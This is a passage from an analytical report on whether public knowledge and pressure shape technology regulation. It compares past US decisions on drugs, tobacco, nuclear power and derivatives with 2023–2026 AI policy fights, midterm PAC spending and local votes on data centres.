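Tobacco and derivatives each appear twice in this table because Congress made very different decisions about them at different times. The entries for technical literacy and political knowledge describe the general public, not specialists.

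| Decision | Technical literacy | Political knowledge | Salience | Intermediaries | Focusing event | Open venue | Immediate outcome | Ten years on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug safety, 1962 | Low | Low | High, briefly | Strong | Thalidomide | Senate inquiry with a bill ready | Strict approval law | In force, but review of old drugs unfinished |
| Tobacco, 1965 | Fairly high | Low | Low | Weak | Surgeon General's report | FTC, until Congress intervened | Mild label, stronger warnings blocked | No agency regulates the product |
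| Nuclear energy, 1974 | Low | Low | Medium | Strong | Oil embargo | Courts and licensing hearings | Safety regulator separated from promotion | Still separate |
| Derivatives, 2000 | Low | Low | Low | Weak | Hedge fund rescue of 1998 | Almost none | Most contracts left unregulated | Largely reversed |
| Tobacco, 2009 | High | Low | Low | Strong | None | Congress | FDA authority, with limits | No picture warnings |
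| Derivatives, 2010 | Low | Partial | High | Active but outnumbered | Financial crisis | Congress | Clearing and reporting rules | Mostly in force |
| Internet copyright, 2012 | Low | Partial | High for a minority | Strong | None | Congress | Bills shelved | No similar law |

Political knowledge is the hardest column to fill, because pollsters rarely asked whether people knew who made the rules. The 2012 protesters at least knew which bills they opposed and whom to contact. In 2010 many people knew which banks had received public money, but probably not who supervised those banks' swaps. Nothing suggests that people knew even this much about the other decisions.

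The evidence on salience is better for some cases than for others. Marshall notes that tobacco policy very rarely ranked among the problems Americans considered most important. Nuclear power gets a "medium" rating for salience because unease about reactors was growing by 1974, though the oil embargo had made people worry more about energy supplies than about safety. The 1998 rescue counts as a focusing event only for people who followed finance.

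The 2000 law gets "almost none" for venues because Congress passed it inside a spending bill. Critics of nuclear power, by contrast, had hearings and the courts, and the 2012 protesters faced a Congress that was mostly uncommitted.

### Which conditions mattered

Broad technical literacy looks neither necessary nor sufficient. Congress passed the drug law without it, and the tobacco companies got the law they wanted in 1965 when most people already knew that smoking caused cancer. High salience across the whole public doesn't look necessary either, given the 2009 tobacco law.

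Capable intermediaries and an open venue are the best candidates for necessary conditions, since both were present in all five decisions that the critics at least partly won. In 1965 and 2000 the intermediaries were weak, and Congress closed the venue or never really opened it. Hindsight may exaggerate this pattern, because it is easy to call a venue open once someone has won there. The FTC is a useful exception because it was open enough to issue a strong rule, and the critics still lost.

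No single condition looks sufficient, but each of the critics' successes followed either a disaster or a split among powerful interests. Drug companies in 1962 and banks in 2010 faced no rival industry of similar strength, but both had just been through a disaster. No comparable disaster preceded the other three decisions. In 1974 President Nixon wanted a new energy agency for his own reasons, in 2009 Philip Morris broke with its competitors, and in 2012 technology companies fought film studios.

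So a combination of capable intermediaries, an open venue, and either a disaster or a divided elite may be sufficient. This explanation fits all seven decisions, but so would many others. Six conditions that are each either present or absent can combine in 64 ways, and seven decisions can cover at most seven of those combinations.

Whether a reform lasts may depend partly on who gains from delay. A company can't sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, so a slow decision costs the company money. Delaying picture warnings on cigarettes helps tobacco companies, because packets stay the same until the FDA has written a rule and defended it in court. Manufacturers challenged the first set of warnings, and judges struck it down in 2012. *Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages* reports that manufacturers won another postponement of the replacement rule in December 2022,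 more than 13 years after the Act.

The 1962 drug law applied to new drugs at once, but drugs approved since 1938 stayed on sale while the government checked whether they worked. Neal Museum's *Drug Regulation in the United States Part II* (2024) says that this testing went on throughout the 1960s. In 1972 a federal judge ruled that the FDA was taking too long to act on the results.

We can't separate the effects of a disaster from those of public attention in these cases, because thalidomide and the financial crisis brought both at once. We also can't separate the work of intermediaries from the public response that made politicians listen to them. The most serious limitation is that most of the public didn't know, in any of the seven decisions, who was writing the rules and who would gain from them, so these cases can't show what a public with that knowledge would have achieved.

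## Surveys of what people know and what they want

Surveys offer a more direct test than these histories of what better-informed people would want. Researchers can compare people who know a lot about a technology with similar people who know little, to see whether they want different rules. If both groups want the same rules, teaching people more is unlikely to change what they ask of officials.

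### California's nuclear vote

In June 1976 Californians voted on Proposition 15, an initiative to restrict nuclear power. According to a White House briefing paper in the Ford Library, the measure would have required the industry to meet conditions that involved the state legislature. If the industry failed, the state would ban new plants and limit existing ones to 60% of capacity, with a further cut each year.

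Hensler and Hensler (1979), in *Evaluating nuclear power*, surveyed a random sample of more than 1,000 adults in California in two rounds for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Most knew very little about nuclear plants, but how much people knew had almost nothing to do with whether they favoured nuclear power. The best predictor of their view was how likely they thought radioactive waste was to harm future generations. Learning more physics would not settle that question, because the answer depends partly on whether companies and governments will look after the waste properly for a very long time.

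The voters still seem to have got what they wanted. The initiative lost by two to one, and RAND's final report says that two-thirds of the public supported further nuclear development and voted accordingly. Six months before the vote, a poll cited in the White House paper had found 55% of voters unfamiliar with the measure and the rest almost evenly split. Many people who first heard of it during the campaign probably voted on their existing opinion of nuclear power, though the campaign may have persuaded some of them. The power company Pacific Gas and Electric had an obvious interest in the result. Its analysis, *California's Proposition 15*, concluded that voters found the measure too drastic, after a campaign that stressed higher bills and lost jobs.

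Learning about reactors could still have changed many people's minds. If learning about waste made some people more worried while learning about coal smoke made others keener on reactors, the two effects could cancel out in the survey's average.

### What a federal agency told Californians

Some of the information circulating before the vote came from the Energy Research and Development Administration, which took over promoting nuclear power when Congress abolished the AEC. Between February and April 1976, it sent its California offices and contractors 78,600 copies of a pamphlet, "Shedding Light on Facts About Nuclear Energy". The agency said it intended the pamphlet to raise morale among contractors' employees working on a new type of reactor.

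Congress's auditors were not convinced, noting that the morale programme had only about 6,750 participants nationwide, who had already received the text in a newsletter (GAO 1976). More than three-quarters of the Californian copies that the auditors could trace went to organisations with no part in the agency's nuclear work, including a 7-Up bottling company. One executive told his employees to share the pamphlet with their neighbours if they agreed that a "no" vote made sense.

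The pamphlet listed as a fact that "key safety systems are tested periodically". The auditors noted that nobody had ever tested emergency cooling on an operating reactor under accident conditions, the weakness critics had exposed at the AEC's hearing a few years earlier. Someone who memorised the pamphlet might have done well in a quiz about reactors and still been wrong about one of the most important points in dispute.

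GAO called the pamphlet propaganda but found no evidence that the agency had deliberately distributed it to defeat the initiative. An agency official disputed the propaganda label. A second GAO review, *Federal Attempts to Influence the Outcome of the June 1976 California Nuclear Referendum* (1978), was more critical of the agency's wider activities. It found that the agency had increased its exhibits, publications and speeches in California before the vote, and that senior officials had intended to present nuclear power favourably and avoid discussing its drawbacks objectively. This was legal because no federal statute barred agencies from trying to influence a state referendum.

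Fewer than 80,000 pamphlets could not by themselves have caused a two-to-one defeat in a state where millions voted. But like the AEC's films, they taught people only some of the facts.

### Does knowing more science change people's attitudes?

Since the 1980s many scientists and officials have assumed, as the AEC did, that people distrust new technologies because they don't understand them. Allum, Sturgis and colleagues (2008), in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*, tested this with 193 national surveys carried out in 40 countries since 1989. The surveys included short quizzes on textbook facts, such as whether lasers work by focusing sound waves (they don't), and questions about attitudes to science. For each survey they estimated

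$$A=b_0+b_1K+b_2\,\text{gender}+b_3\,\text{age}+b_4\,\text{education}+e$$

where $A$ is a person's attitude, $K$ is the quiz score and $e$ is everything else that affects the attitude. The number of interest is $b_1$, which measures how attitudes differ between people who have different scores but are of the same gender, age and education.

They pooled 499 such estimates and found that people who knew more were slightly more positive about science in general. The link varied little between countries but considerably more between technologies. In an earlier British study they review, people with more scientific knowledge were more favourable to science as a whole but less favourable to research on human embryos. *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024) used a 2018 survey to extend the comparison to 144 countries and found the same positive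 link in all but one.

On this evidence, science lessons would make people a little friendlier to science rather than more suspicious of it. They wouldn't necessarily want weaker rules, since someone can admire vaccine scientists and still want regulators to test every vaccine strictly. The quizzes also covered only technical facts, so we can't tell from the results how people would react to learning who writes the rules and who profits from them.

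Averages can also hide disagreement. In *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, Drummond and Fischhoff (2017) used a large American survey to study six subjects. According to a summary by Carnegie Mellon University, where Fischhoff works, Americans were divided by politics and religion on stem cell research, the big bang and human evolution, and by politics alone on climate change. On all four, people with more education and scientific knowledge were further apart. The survey showed little sign of this on genetically modified food and nanotechnology.

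Drummond and Fischhoff suggest that knowledge may help people defend positions they hold for other reasons. People who know more science may also follow politics more closely, and so learn sooner what their side is supposed to think. Either way, more knowledge may bring people together on a technology only until the parties take opposite sides on it.

### Voting by cue

Voters may not need much knowledge if they can rely on someone else's judgement. The best-known evidence for this also comes from a Californian ballot. In November 1988 the state's voters faced five competing measures on insurance reform, from insurers, trial lawyers and consumer campaigners. The measures were long and technical, and the insurance industry spent tens of millions of dollars on the campaign.

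For *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (1994), the political scientist Arthur Lupia surveyed 339 voters as they left polling places in Los Angeles County. He asked them about the details of insurance ballot measures and whether they knew which ones the insurance industry supported. Voters who knew few of the details but knew the industry's position voted much as the best-informed voters did, while those who knew neither voted differently. The only measure that passed ordered insurers to cut their rates, and the industry had fought it.

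So drivers could rely on one political fact instead of many technical ones. This worked because they could safely assume that what insurers wanted on rates was bad for them. Voters have no equally simple test for AI policy, since some developers support regulation, and a regulation they support might protect the public, burden their smaller rivals, or both.

Americans are suspicious of the rules AI companies propose. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a June survey of 1,690 adults, only about 9% thought these rules are designed mainly to protect the public. This suspicion is some defence against capture, but a voter who opposed everything an AI company supported would also reject any good rules it backed.

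An endorsement from a trusted outsider would be a better cue. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 48% of Americans named independent experts among the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI. A new federal agency came second at 33%, and 21% named AI companies.

People also have to notice when an adviser has something to gain, and technical literacy may help with that. In *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, participants rated how much they believed a scientific claim that someone else disputed. On average, they believed the claim a little more when the person disputing it had a vested interest, and more again when that person wasn't an expert in the subject. But only participants with greater scientific literacy adjusted their belief in these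 ways. Literacy wasn't assigned at random, so general education might explain the difference. Still, the result suggests that knowing some science could help people resist an industry's arguments, even if it doesn't change which rules they initially want.

### What Americans want from AI regulation

Every major poll on the subject in 2026 found that most Americans favour more or stricter AI regulation, though the size of the majority depends a lot on the question. The table compares Navigator's poll with Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), YouGov (2026), Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*.

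| Poll | Date and sample | Question | Share for more or stricter rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September, adults nationwide | Should AI developers have to meet independent safety standards, even if it slows development? | 86% |
| YouGov | 31 March to 2 April, 1,099 adult citizens | Should AI be more regulated, less regulated or neither? | 75% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June to 19 July, 1,320 adults | Has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | 68% |
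| Navigator Research | October, adults nationwide | Do you want more or less regulation of AI? | 66% |
| Rutgers | 5 July to 1 August, 5,154 adults | Strict regulation because of AI's risks, or minimal regulation to promote innovation? | 59% |

Quinnipiac's question drew the most support even though it mentioned a drawback. "Independent safety standards" sound hard to object to, and the only drawback mentioned was slower development, which many people would welcome. In a late-September AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, described in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), 64% said that AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Support for strict rules was lower in the Rutgers poll, which presented innovation as a benefit of light regulation, but respondents still favored strict regulation by more than two to one.

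People who want regulation don't necessarily expect it to work. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But in a February survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 67% had "not too much" confidence or "none" in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in August 2024. A smaller share, 59%, said the same about companies' ability to develop and use AI responsibly.

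According to Labow, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said that neither party would do a good job. The election models depend on voters being ready to switch parties, but a voter who thinks both are equally bad on AI has no reason to switch over it, however strongly she feels. This may limit the public's influence more than any lack of support for regulation does.

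Some attitudes to AI have begun to follow party loyalties. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans told the Rutgers researchers they were confident AI would act in the public interest. By the summer of 2026 the figures had nearly reversed, to 44% and 56%. The change of party in the White House is a likelier explanation than the two groups having learned opposite facts about AI in under two years. Their views on regulation stayed much closer, with 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans in favour of strict rules. If the parties do take opposite sides on those rules, Drummond and Fischhoff's results suggest that the best-informed voters would be the most divided.

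### How much people know about AI

Most surveys ask people how familiar they are with AI, which is a poor measure of what they know. Researchers at Rutgers also tested people's knowledge. In the summer of 2026, 59% of adults said they understood the basics of how AI works, up from 50% in late 2024. But when asked which of 12 statements about AI were accurate, they scored 48% on average, about what random guessing would give. Among people who used AI every day, 82% said they understood the basics, but they scored only 49%. As with social media, using AI seems to have taught people very little about it.

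In several studies for *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel found that people who scored lower on tests of AI knowledge were generally keener to use AI. These people were more likely to see AI as magical, and to feel awe when it did something that seems to need human qualities, such as writing a poem. They were not keener because they thought AI more capable or more ethical than other people did. The link between low scores and keenness was weaker for tasks that don't seem distinctively human.

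*Survey Highlights an Emerging Divide Over Artificial Intelligence in the U.S.*, which covers an earlier wave of the Rutgers survey, reports that in late 2024 people with higher incomes and more education knew more about AI and also used and trusted it more. This need not contradict the finding above, because richer and better-educated people differ from others in many ways, including what their jobs require and how much they gain from new technology. Those differences could lead them to trust AI more even if knowledge on its own made people warier.

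Neither result settles what people want from regulators, because people can want to use a product and still want it regulated. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reported a wide gap between heavy users of AI and the general public, and there is one on some questions. In Navigator's poll, 40% of frequent users were more hopeful than anxious about AI, compared with 11% of people who rarely or never used it. Yet 62% of frequent users wanted more regulation, only four points below the figure for everyone.

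The Annenberg survey had similar results. Among people who hadn't used AI in the past month, 71% said the government had done too little to regulate it, as did 70% of light users and 63% of heavy users. The difference between non-users and heavy users could be due to chance, though there was a similar one in the spring. So experience with AI changes how people feel about it far more than whether they want it regulated.

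These polls provide much less evidence about political knowledge. None of them seems to have tested whether people knew which bodies were writing rules for AI or which companies were lobbying them. Annenberg came closest in the spring, when it asked whether the federal government or the states should take the lead in regulating AI. One in three adults was not sure, including 42% of those who hadn't used AI recently. People can reasonably be undecided about that, but someone who doesn't know which government should act will find it hard to know whom to blame.

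### How AI ranks against other issues

Americans became worried about AI before they treated it as a political priority. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys in which the share of adults more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. The figure was again 52% when Pew Research Center (2026) asked in June 2026. Other measures have risen more recently. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, and was 53% in September.

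For most of this time, the public gave AI low priority. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risks, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including the United States. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) reports that AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Navigator's polls then show a steep rise in the share of Americans who chose AI as one of the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on.

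| Poll | Share naming AI among their top five issues |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | 7% |
| August 2026 | 11% |
| September 2026 | 16% |
| October 2026 | 21% |

By October AI was level with crime and taxes, but still far behind the cost of living (61%), jobs and the economy (44%) and healthcare (41%). A person can also rank AI among her top five issues without letting it affect her vote. An exit poll from the November 2026 midterm elections is a more direct test of whether AI affected votes.

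Nothing suggests that a sudden gain in knowledge caused the rise. Quinnipiac's pollsters mention that warnings about rogue AI agents had been in the news shortly before their September survey, and such news can lead people to rank an issue higher without learning anything about how it is regulated.

Opinion moved fastest on data centres, which people could see near their homes. The Annenberg researchers interviewed 1,241 people in early spring 2026 and again that summer. Opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61%. The share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65% to 68%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Residents can name the company that wants to build a data centre and can usually find the local officials who will decide, but they have neither advantage with national AI rules.

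### Which messages about AI move people

Campaigners have tried to find out which risks would prompt more people to act. In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. The themes were jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and human extinction. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set. Each message appeared about 3,500 times, and it scored well if people chose it as the most compelling more often than the least.

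Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children, which were the most consistent. Messages about human extinction did worst overall. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk about harms that people can picture in their own lives.

The method forces people to choose, so it ranks messages without measuring how strong any of them is. The winning message might persuade hardly anyone to sign a petition, or even the losing one might persuade some people. The study also had no control group that saw no message, and the researchers didn't check whether participants later took any action. The researchers say openly that they wanted to mobilise the public. That aim is a reason for caution about their advice, but it doesn't obviously favour one theme over another.

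Their focus groups point to a problem with jobs, the most popular theme. People cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Lauren Willis had a similar worry about financial education. People also tend to think that other workers will suffer, rather than themselves. In the Annenberg surveys, 58% of adults expected AI to hurt employment over ten years, but only 29% were worried about losing their own job or working hours.

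A better-controlled set of experiments gives a less gloomy view of warnings about extinction. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi randomly assigned 10,800 people to see different kinds of headlines about AI. People who saw headlines about catastrophe became more concerned about catastrophic risks and stayed just as concerned about present harms. Throughout the experiments, people worried more about present harms. The two studies are compatible, since a message can change what people believe without being the one most likely to make them act.

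The ranking may also be out of date. By September 2026, 73% of adults in Quinnipiac's poll were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 38% were very concerned. When Navigator asked people in October to pick their two biggest worries, 44% chose safety and security, more than any other category. That category included scams and cyberattacks as well as threats to humanity, so the result doesn't show how a message about extinction alone would do now.

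The bigger gap for the question of capture is that neither study tested how people respond to learning that a particular company helped write a particular rule. Both tested messages about the technology's dangers or benefits. The closest theme was inequality, and people were more likely to pick its messages as the least persuasive. But those messages were general complaints about unfairness, much vaguer than the news of Citigroup's part in the 2013 swaps bill.

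## Industry influence and public pressure in AI policy, 2023 to 2026

Researchers who look for capture in AI policy have mostly relied on interviews with insiders and counts of news stories. Few have had evidence as direct as Citigroup's draft of the swaps bill. The public and its allies have had several chances to resist industry influence, in Congress, in elections and in local votes on data centres.

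### What studies of capture can prove

Wei and colleagues asked their 17 experts how AI companies influence American policy. Fifteen named agenda-setting, or steering which problems policymakers discuss. Thirteen named advocacy such as lobbying, ten named influence over academic research, and nine named management of the information policymakers receive. Seven named influence over the media, and seven named cultural capture, in which officials defer to people of higher status, as James Kwak described in finance.

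Interviews like these help researchers find where to look, because insiders know about meetings and habits that leave no public record. But Wei and colleagues counted experts rather than policy decisions, so their figures don't show that agenda-setting changes more policies than lobbying does, or that either has changed any particular rule. Agenda-setting is especially hard to prove. If Congress never discusses a problem, there is no draft to compare with an industry's proposal, and legislators may have ignored the problem for reasons of their own.

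Birhane and colleagues relied on 100 news stories, which other people can check. They took 25 from a collection that researchers had assembled because the stories were about capture, and 75 from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group and 3% of the second, and people moving between government and industry jobs appeared in 24% and 5%. The first group probably exaggerates how common these practices are, since the researchers were looking for them, while the second probably understates them because Reuters can't report undisclosed meetings.

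Birhane and colleagues found at least one mechanism of capture in all but 11 of the Reuters articles, but their broad list of mechanisms includes exaggerating what a product can do and disregarding copyright or privacy law. A company can do these things without changing a rule or winning over a regulator. The researchers acknowledge that their results can't link the mechanisms to what regulators later did.

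One case that Birhane and colleagues mention comes closer to proof of industry influence. Industry helped draft the European Union AI Act's code of practice for companies that make general-purpose AI models. Critics cited by Birhane and colleagues complain that each draft was weaker than the last, until protections for human rights became optional. Anyone can compare the drafts to check whether the text changed. It is harder to show that companies caused the change, because the head of the European Commission was also calling for less regulation.

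*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep competitors out. It expects teachers, doctors, lawyers and other professions whose work AI threatens to try to influence a central AI regulator too. If they won rules that protected their incomes but harmed patients or clients, a public that disliked AI might well approve. *Law Proofing the Future* warns that when anxious voters demand quick action, lawmakers who know little about AI turn for advice to the people who know most, many of whom work for the dominant companies. Public pressure could then produce a law that those companies had shaped.

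### The fight over state laws

States have passed far more AI laws than Congress has, and much of the industry wants a single national law to override them, an approach called federal preemption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. Supporters of the ban had put it in a huge budget bill, much as Congress had used spending bills to deregulate derivatives. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, later said she hadn't known the ban was in it.

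On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban on state AI regulation. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had opposed it, along with 17 Republican governors, child safety groups and musicians. Senator Marsha Blackburn's state, Tennessee, had passed a law to protect singers from AI imitations of their voices. She negotiated a shorter ban with Senator Ted Cruz, the main supporter, then abandoned the compromise and helped lead the effort to remove the ban. After the deal collapsed, Cruz voted against his own provision, so the 99–1 vote overstates how many senators opposed preemption.

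There is little sign that mass pressure produced the vote. Five months later, AI was still a low priority for most Americans. State officials were defending their own powers, and specialist groups had read a provision that at least one member of the House had missed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the ban, while other large companies wanted it. The vote fits the pattern of earlier successes, which also had capable intermediaries, an open venue and a split among powerful interests.

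Supporters of preemption tried again in late 2025, when Republican leaders failed to attach it to the annual defence bill. President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December that set up a Justice Department team to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money. Birhane and colleagues incorrectly describe the order as banning state AI regulation, which a president cannot do because he has no power to repeal state laws. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a preemption law, but told them to leave in place state rules on child safety and most state rules on data centres, two subjects on which ordinary voters were likely to notice a change.

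States passed some rules for frontier AI, the most capable models. A California law of September 2025 requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, with fines of up to \$30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to changes that cut the maximum to \$3 million. Technology companies had lobbied for a weaker law, but Hochul also wanted New York's rules to match California's, so the smaller fines suggest capture but don't prove it. Few voters would have followed the negotiations.

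Congress had still not passed a preemption law when the midterms came. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that some Democrats feared Republicans would push one through between the election and the start of the new Congress. One possible vehicle was the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Two weeks after Democrats won both chambers, Trahan released a new version, which would create a federal "floor", according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). States can normally go beyond a floor, whereas the 2025 ban would have stopped them from enforcing most of their own rules.

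### How much the industry spent on the midterms

AI companies' executives and investors spent money on the 2026 elections mainly through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with candidates. The biggest network, Leading the Future, wanted light regulation and one national rulebook in place of state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it \$25 million each, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, was also among its largest donors. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the network's goals as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. A rival network, Public First, wanted stronger safeguards and had significant support from Anthropic.

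Published totals for this spending differ because they cover different things. The \$250 million in White (2026), *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, includes about \$170 million from the cryptocurrency industry. The remaining amount for AI, about \$80 million, is consistent with the \$79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The \$50.7 million in Sledge (2026), *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, covers only the two main networks and only the primaries.

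The \$79 million total for all AI groups counts only spending on congressional races, so it can be lower than what Leading the Future alone spent on everything. That group started with about \$100 million and ended with just over \$20 million, so it appears to have spent around \$80 million. The part not spent on congressional races presumably went to state politics, general advertising and running costs.

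More than a quarter of the \$79 million went to one primary. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, ran for the Democratic nomination in a New York City congressional district in June and came second. Sledge calculates that the two networks spent \$21.3 million supporting or opposing him. Stan gives slightly higher figures, more than \$8.1 million against Bores and about \$15 million for him, perhaps because they include later filings or smaller affiliated groups.

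Leading the Future had punished Bores for regulating AI, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. It isn't clear that the money decided the race, since Bores's supporters spent nearly twice as much as his opponents. In the election models, an industry pays to change candidates' positions, but here neither of the top two candidates took the position Leading the Future wanted. The spending may still have worked as a warning to other state legislators, who now know how much a company's backers might spend against them.

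### What the candidates' results show

After the primary, Leading the Future became much more cautious. It spent about \$10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The network spent heavily in only one competitive race, supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Stan puts the spending on Graham at \$4.8 million, while *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), published the morning after the vote, gives nearly \$4.1 million.

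White's article also lists smaller amounts that AI groups spent on other close races.

| Race | Main AI spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| North Carolina, District 1 | Leading the Future: \$509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in her primary; Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger rules: \$612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado, District 8 | Public First: \$600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
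| Alabama, District 2 | Public First: \$960,000 for Rhett Marques in his primary | Marques lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: \$263,000 for Pete Ricketts in his primary | Ricketts won |
| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group: just over \$1 million for Mike Rogers | Rogers lost |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: \$810,000 for Susan Collins | Collins lost |

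All the candidates in the table are Republicans, and only one of them won. Democrats won almost everywhere in November, so groups that backed Republicans in close races usually lost, whatever their position on AI policy. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but it had backed losing Republicans too.

Win rates can also exaggerate a group's influence, because a group can raise its rate by giving small amounts to candidates who are going to win anyway. The cryptocurrency network Fairshake, whose methods Leading the Future had copied, advertised a success rate of about 92%. White shows that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. The best-known defeat for technology money, Sherrod Brown's victory in Ohio despite \$64 million of spending against him, was also mainly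 a defeat for cryptocurrency money.

The change in the AI donors' behaviour is stronger evidence than the results. Leading the Future received no new donations between July and September (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Donors may have concluded that their support had become a liability to candidates, as the election models predict when informed voters dislike a rule enough. But they may only have switched to lobbying, which attracts far less attention than television advertising. POGO reports that lobbying by the major AI companies rose sharply in the same July to September quarter.

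### A contest between companies

Much of the money spent in support of regulation came from people tied to Anthropic. Amodei gave Public First \$1 million. Anthropic itself gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with the network, on the condition that the nonprofit not spend it on elections. The condition has limited effect because a group that receives money for its other work can save its unrestricted funds for campaigns.

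The midterms were partly a contest between two sets of wealthy people with different plans for regulating the same industry. Public First's position was closer to what most people told pollsters they wanted, but the rules it favours might still not serve the public. Some of the money on that side came from sources other than Anthropic. The cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen funded a group that spent \$977,000 to help Manny Rutinel win the Democratic primary for the Colorado seat held by Evans. The Guardrails Alliance describes itself as a group of workers and activists.

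The division makes it harder to measure the public's influence, because public concern and pro-regulation funding grew at the same time. Anthropic funded advertisements that may have raised concern about AI, and that concern made the funding more effective.

### Forty votes against data centres

Voters had a more direct say on data centres, deciding 41 local ballot measures in ten states on 3 November 2026. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) found that the side opposing development won 40 of them. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement to review certain large developments. *It was a data center election after all* (Reason, 2026), published the day after the vote, counted two exceptions,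 but Bonatesta's later count accounts for every measure.

Some of these votes were advisory, but others had immediate force. Five places banned data centres completely and 12 adopted partial bans. Four towns in Ohio banned any that use more than 25 megawatts (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). The measures weren't a random sample of American opinion, since more than half were in Ohio and a question usually gets on the ballot because local people have organised to put it there. But the results can't be attributed to one party's voters. The Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily points out in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) that Republican and Democratic areas voted in much the same way.

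The reasons people gave were mostly local: electricity bills, water, noise and the amount of land used. Residents can learn about these without knowing how a model works. Mills also describes focus groups run by Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster. When moderators explained that data centres power services such as Netflix and satellite navigation, some participants understood the explanation but didn't change their minds, replying that those services already worked well and they saw no need for more buildings.

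Candidates responded too. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans had all promised to be tough on data centres. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor who lost in Texas, had also become more sceptical of them as the election approached. One would expect such movement if both parties thought votes were at stake.

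### Did AI decide how people voted?

Exit polls suggest that AI mattered a great deal to voters in the 2026 elections, while other polls suggest that it hardly mattered, largely because they asked different questions. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that over half of voters leaving the polls called data centres a major factor in their vote. A voter could say the same about prices, healthcare and several other issues, whereas the other polls made people choose a single issue. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites two of those polls, and Mills and Reason cite one each.

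| Poll | What voters had to say | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, October | The most important issue in deciding their vote, in their own words | Under 0.5% named AI or data centres |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove their vote | 1% chose AI, the lowest of the options |
| NBC News, October | The most important issue facing the country | 3% chose data centres |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | The most important problem facing the country | 3% chose AI |
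| Exit poll, 3 November | Whether data centres were a major factor in their vote | Over half said they were |

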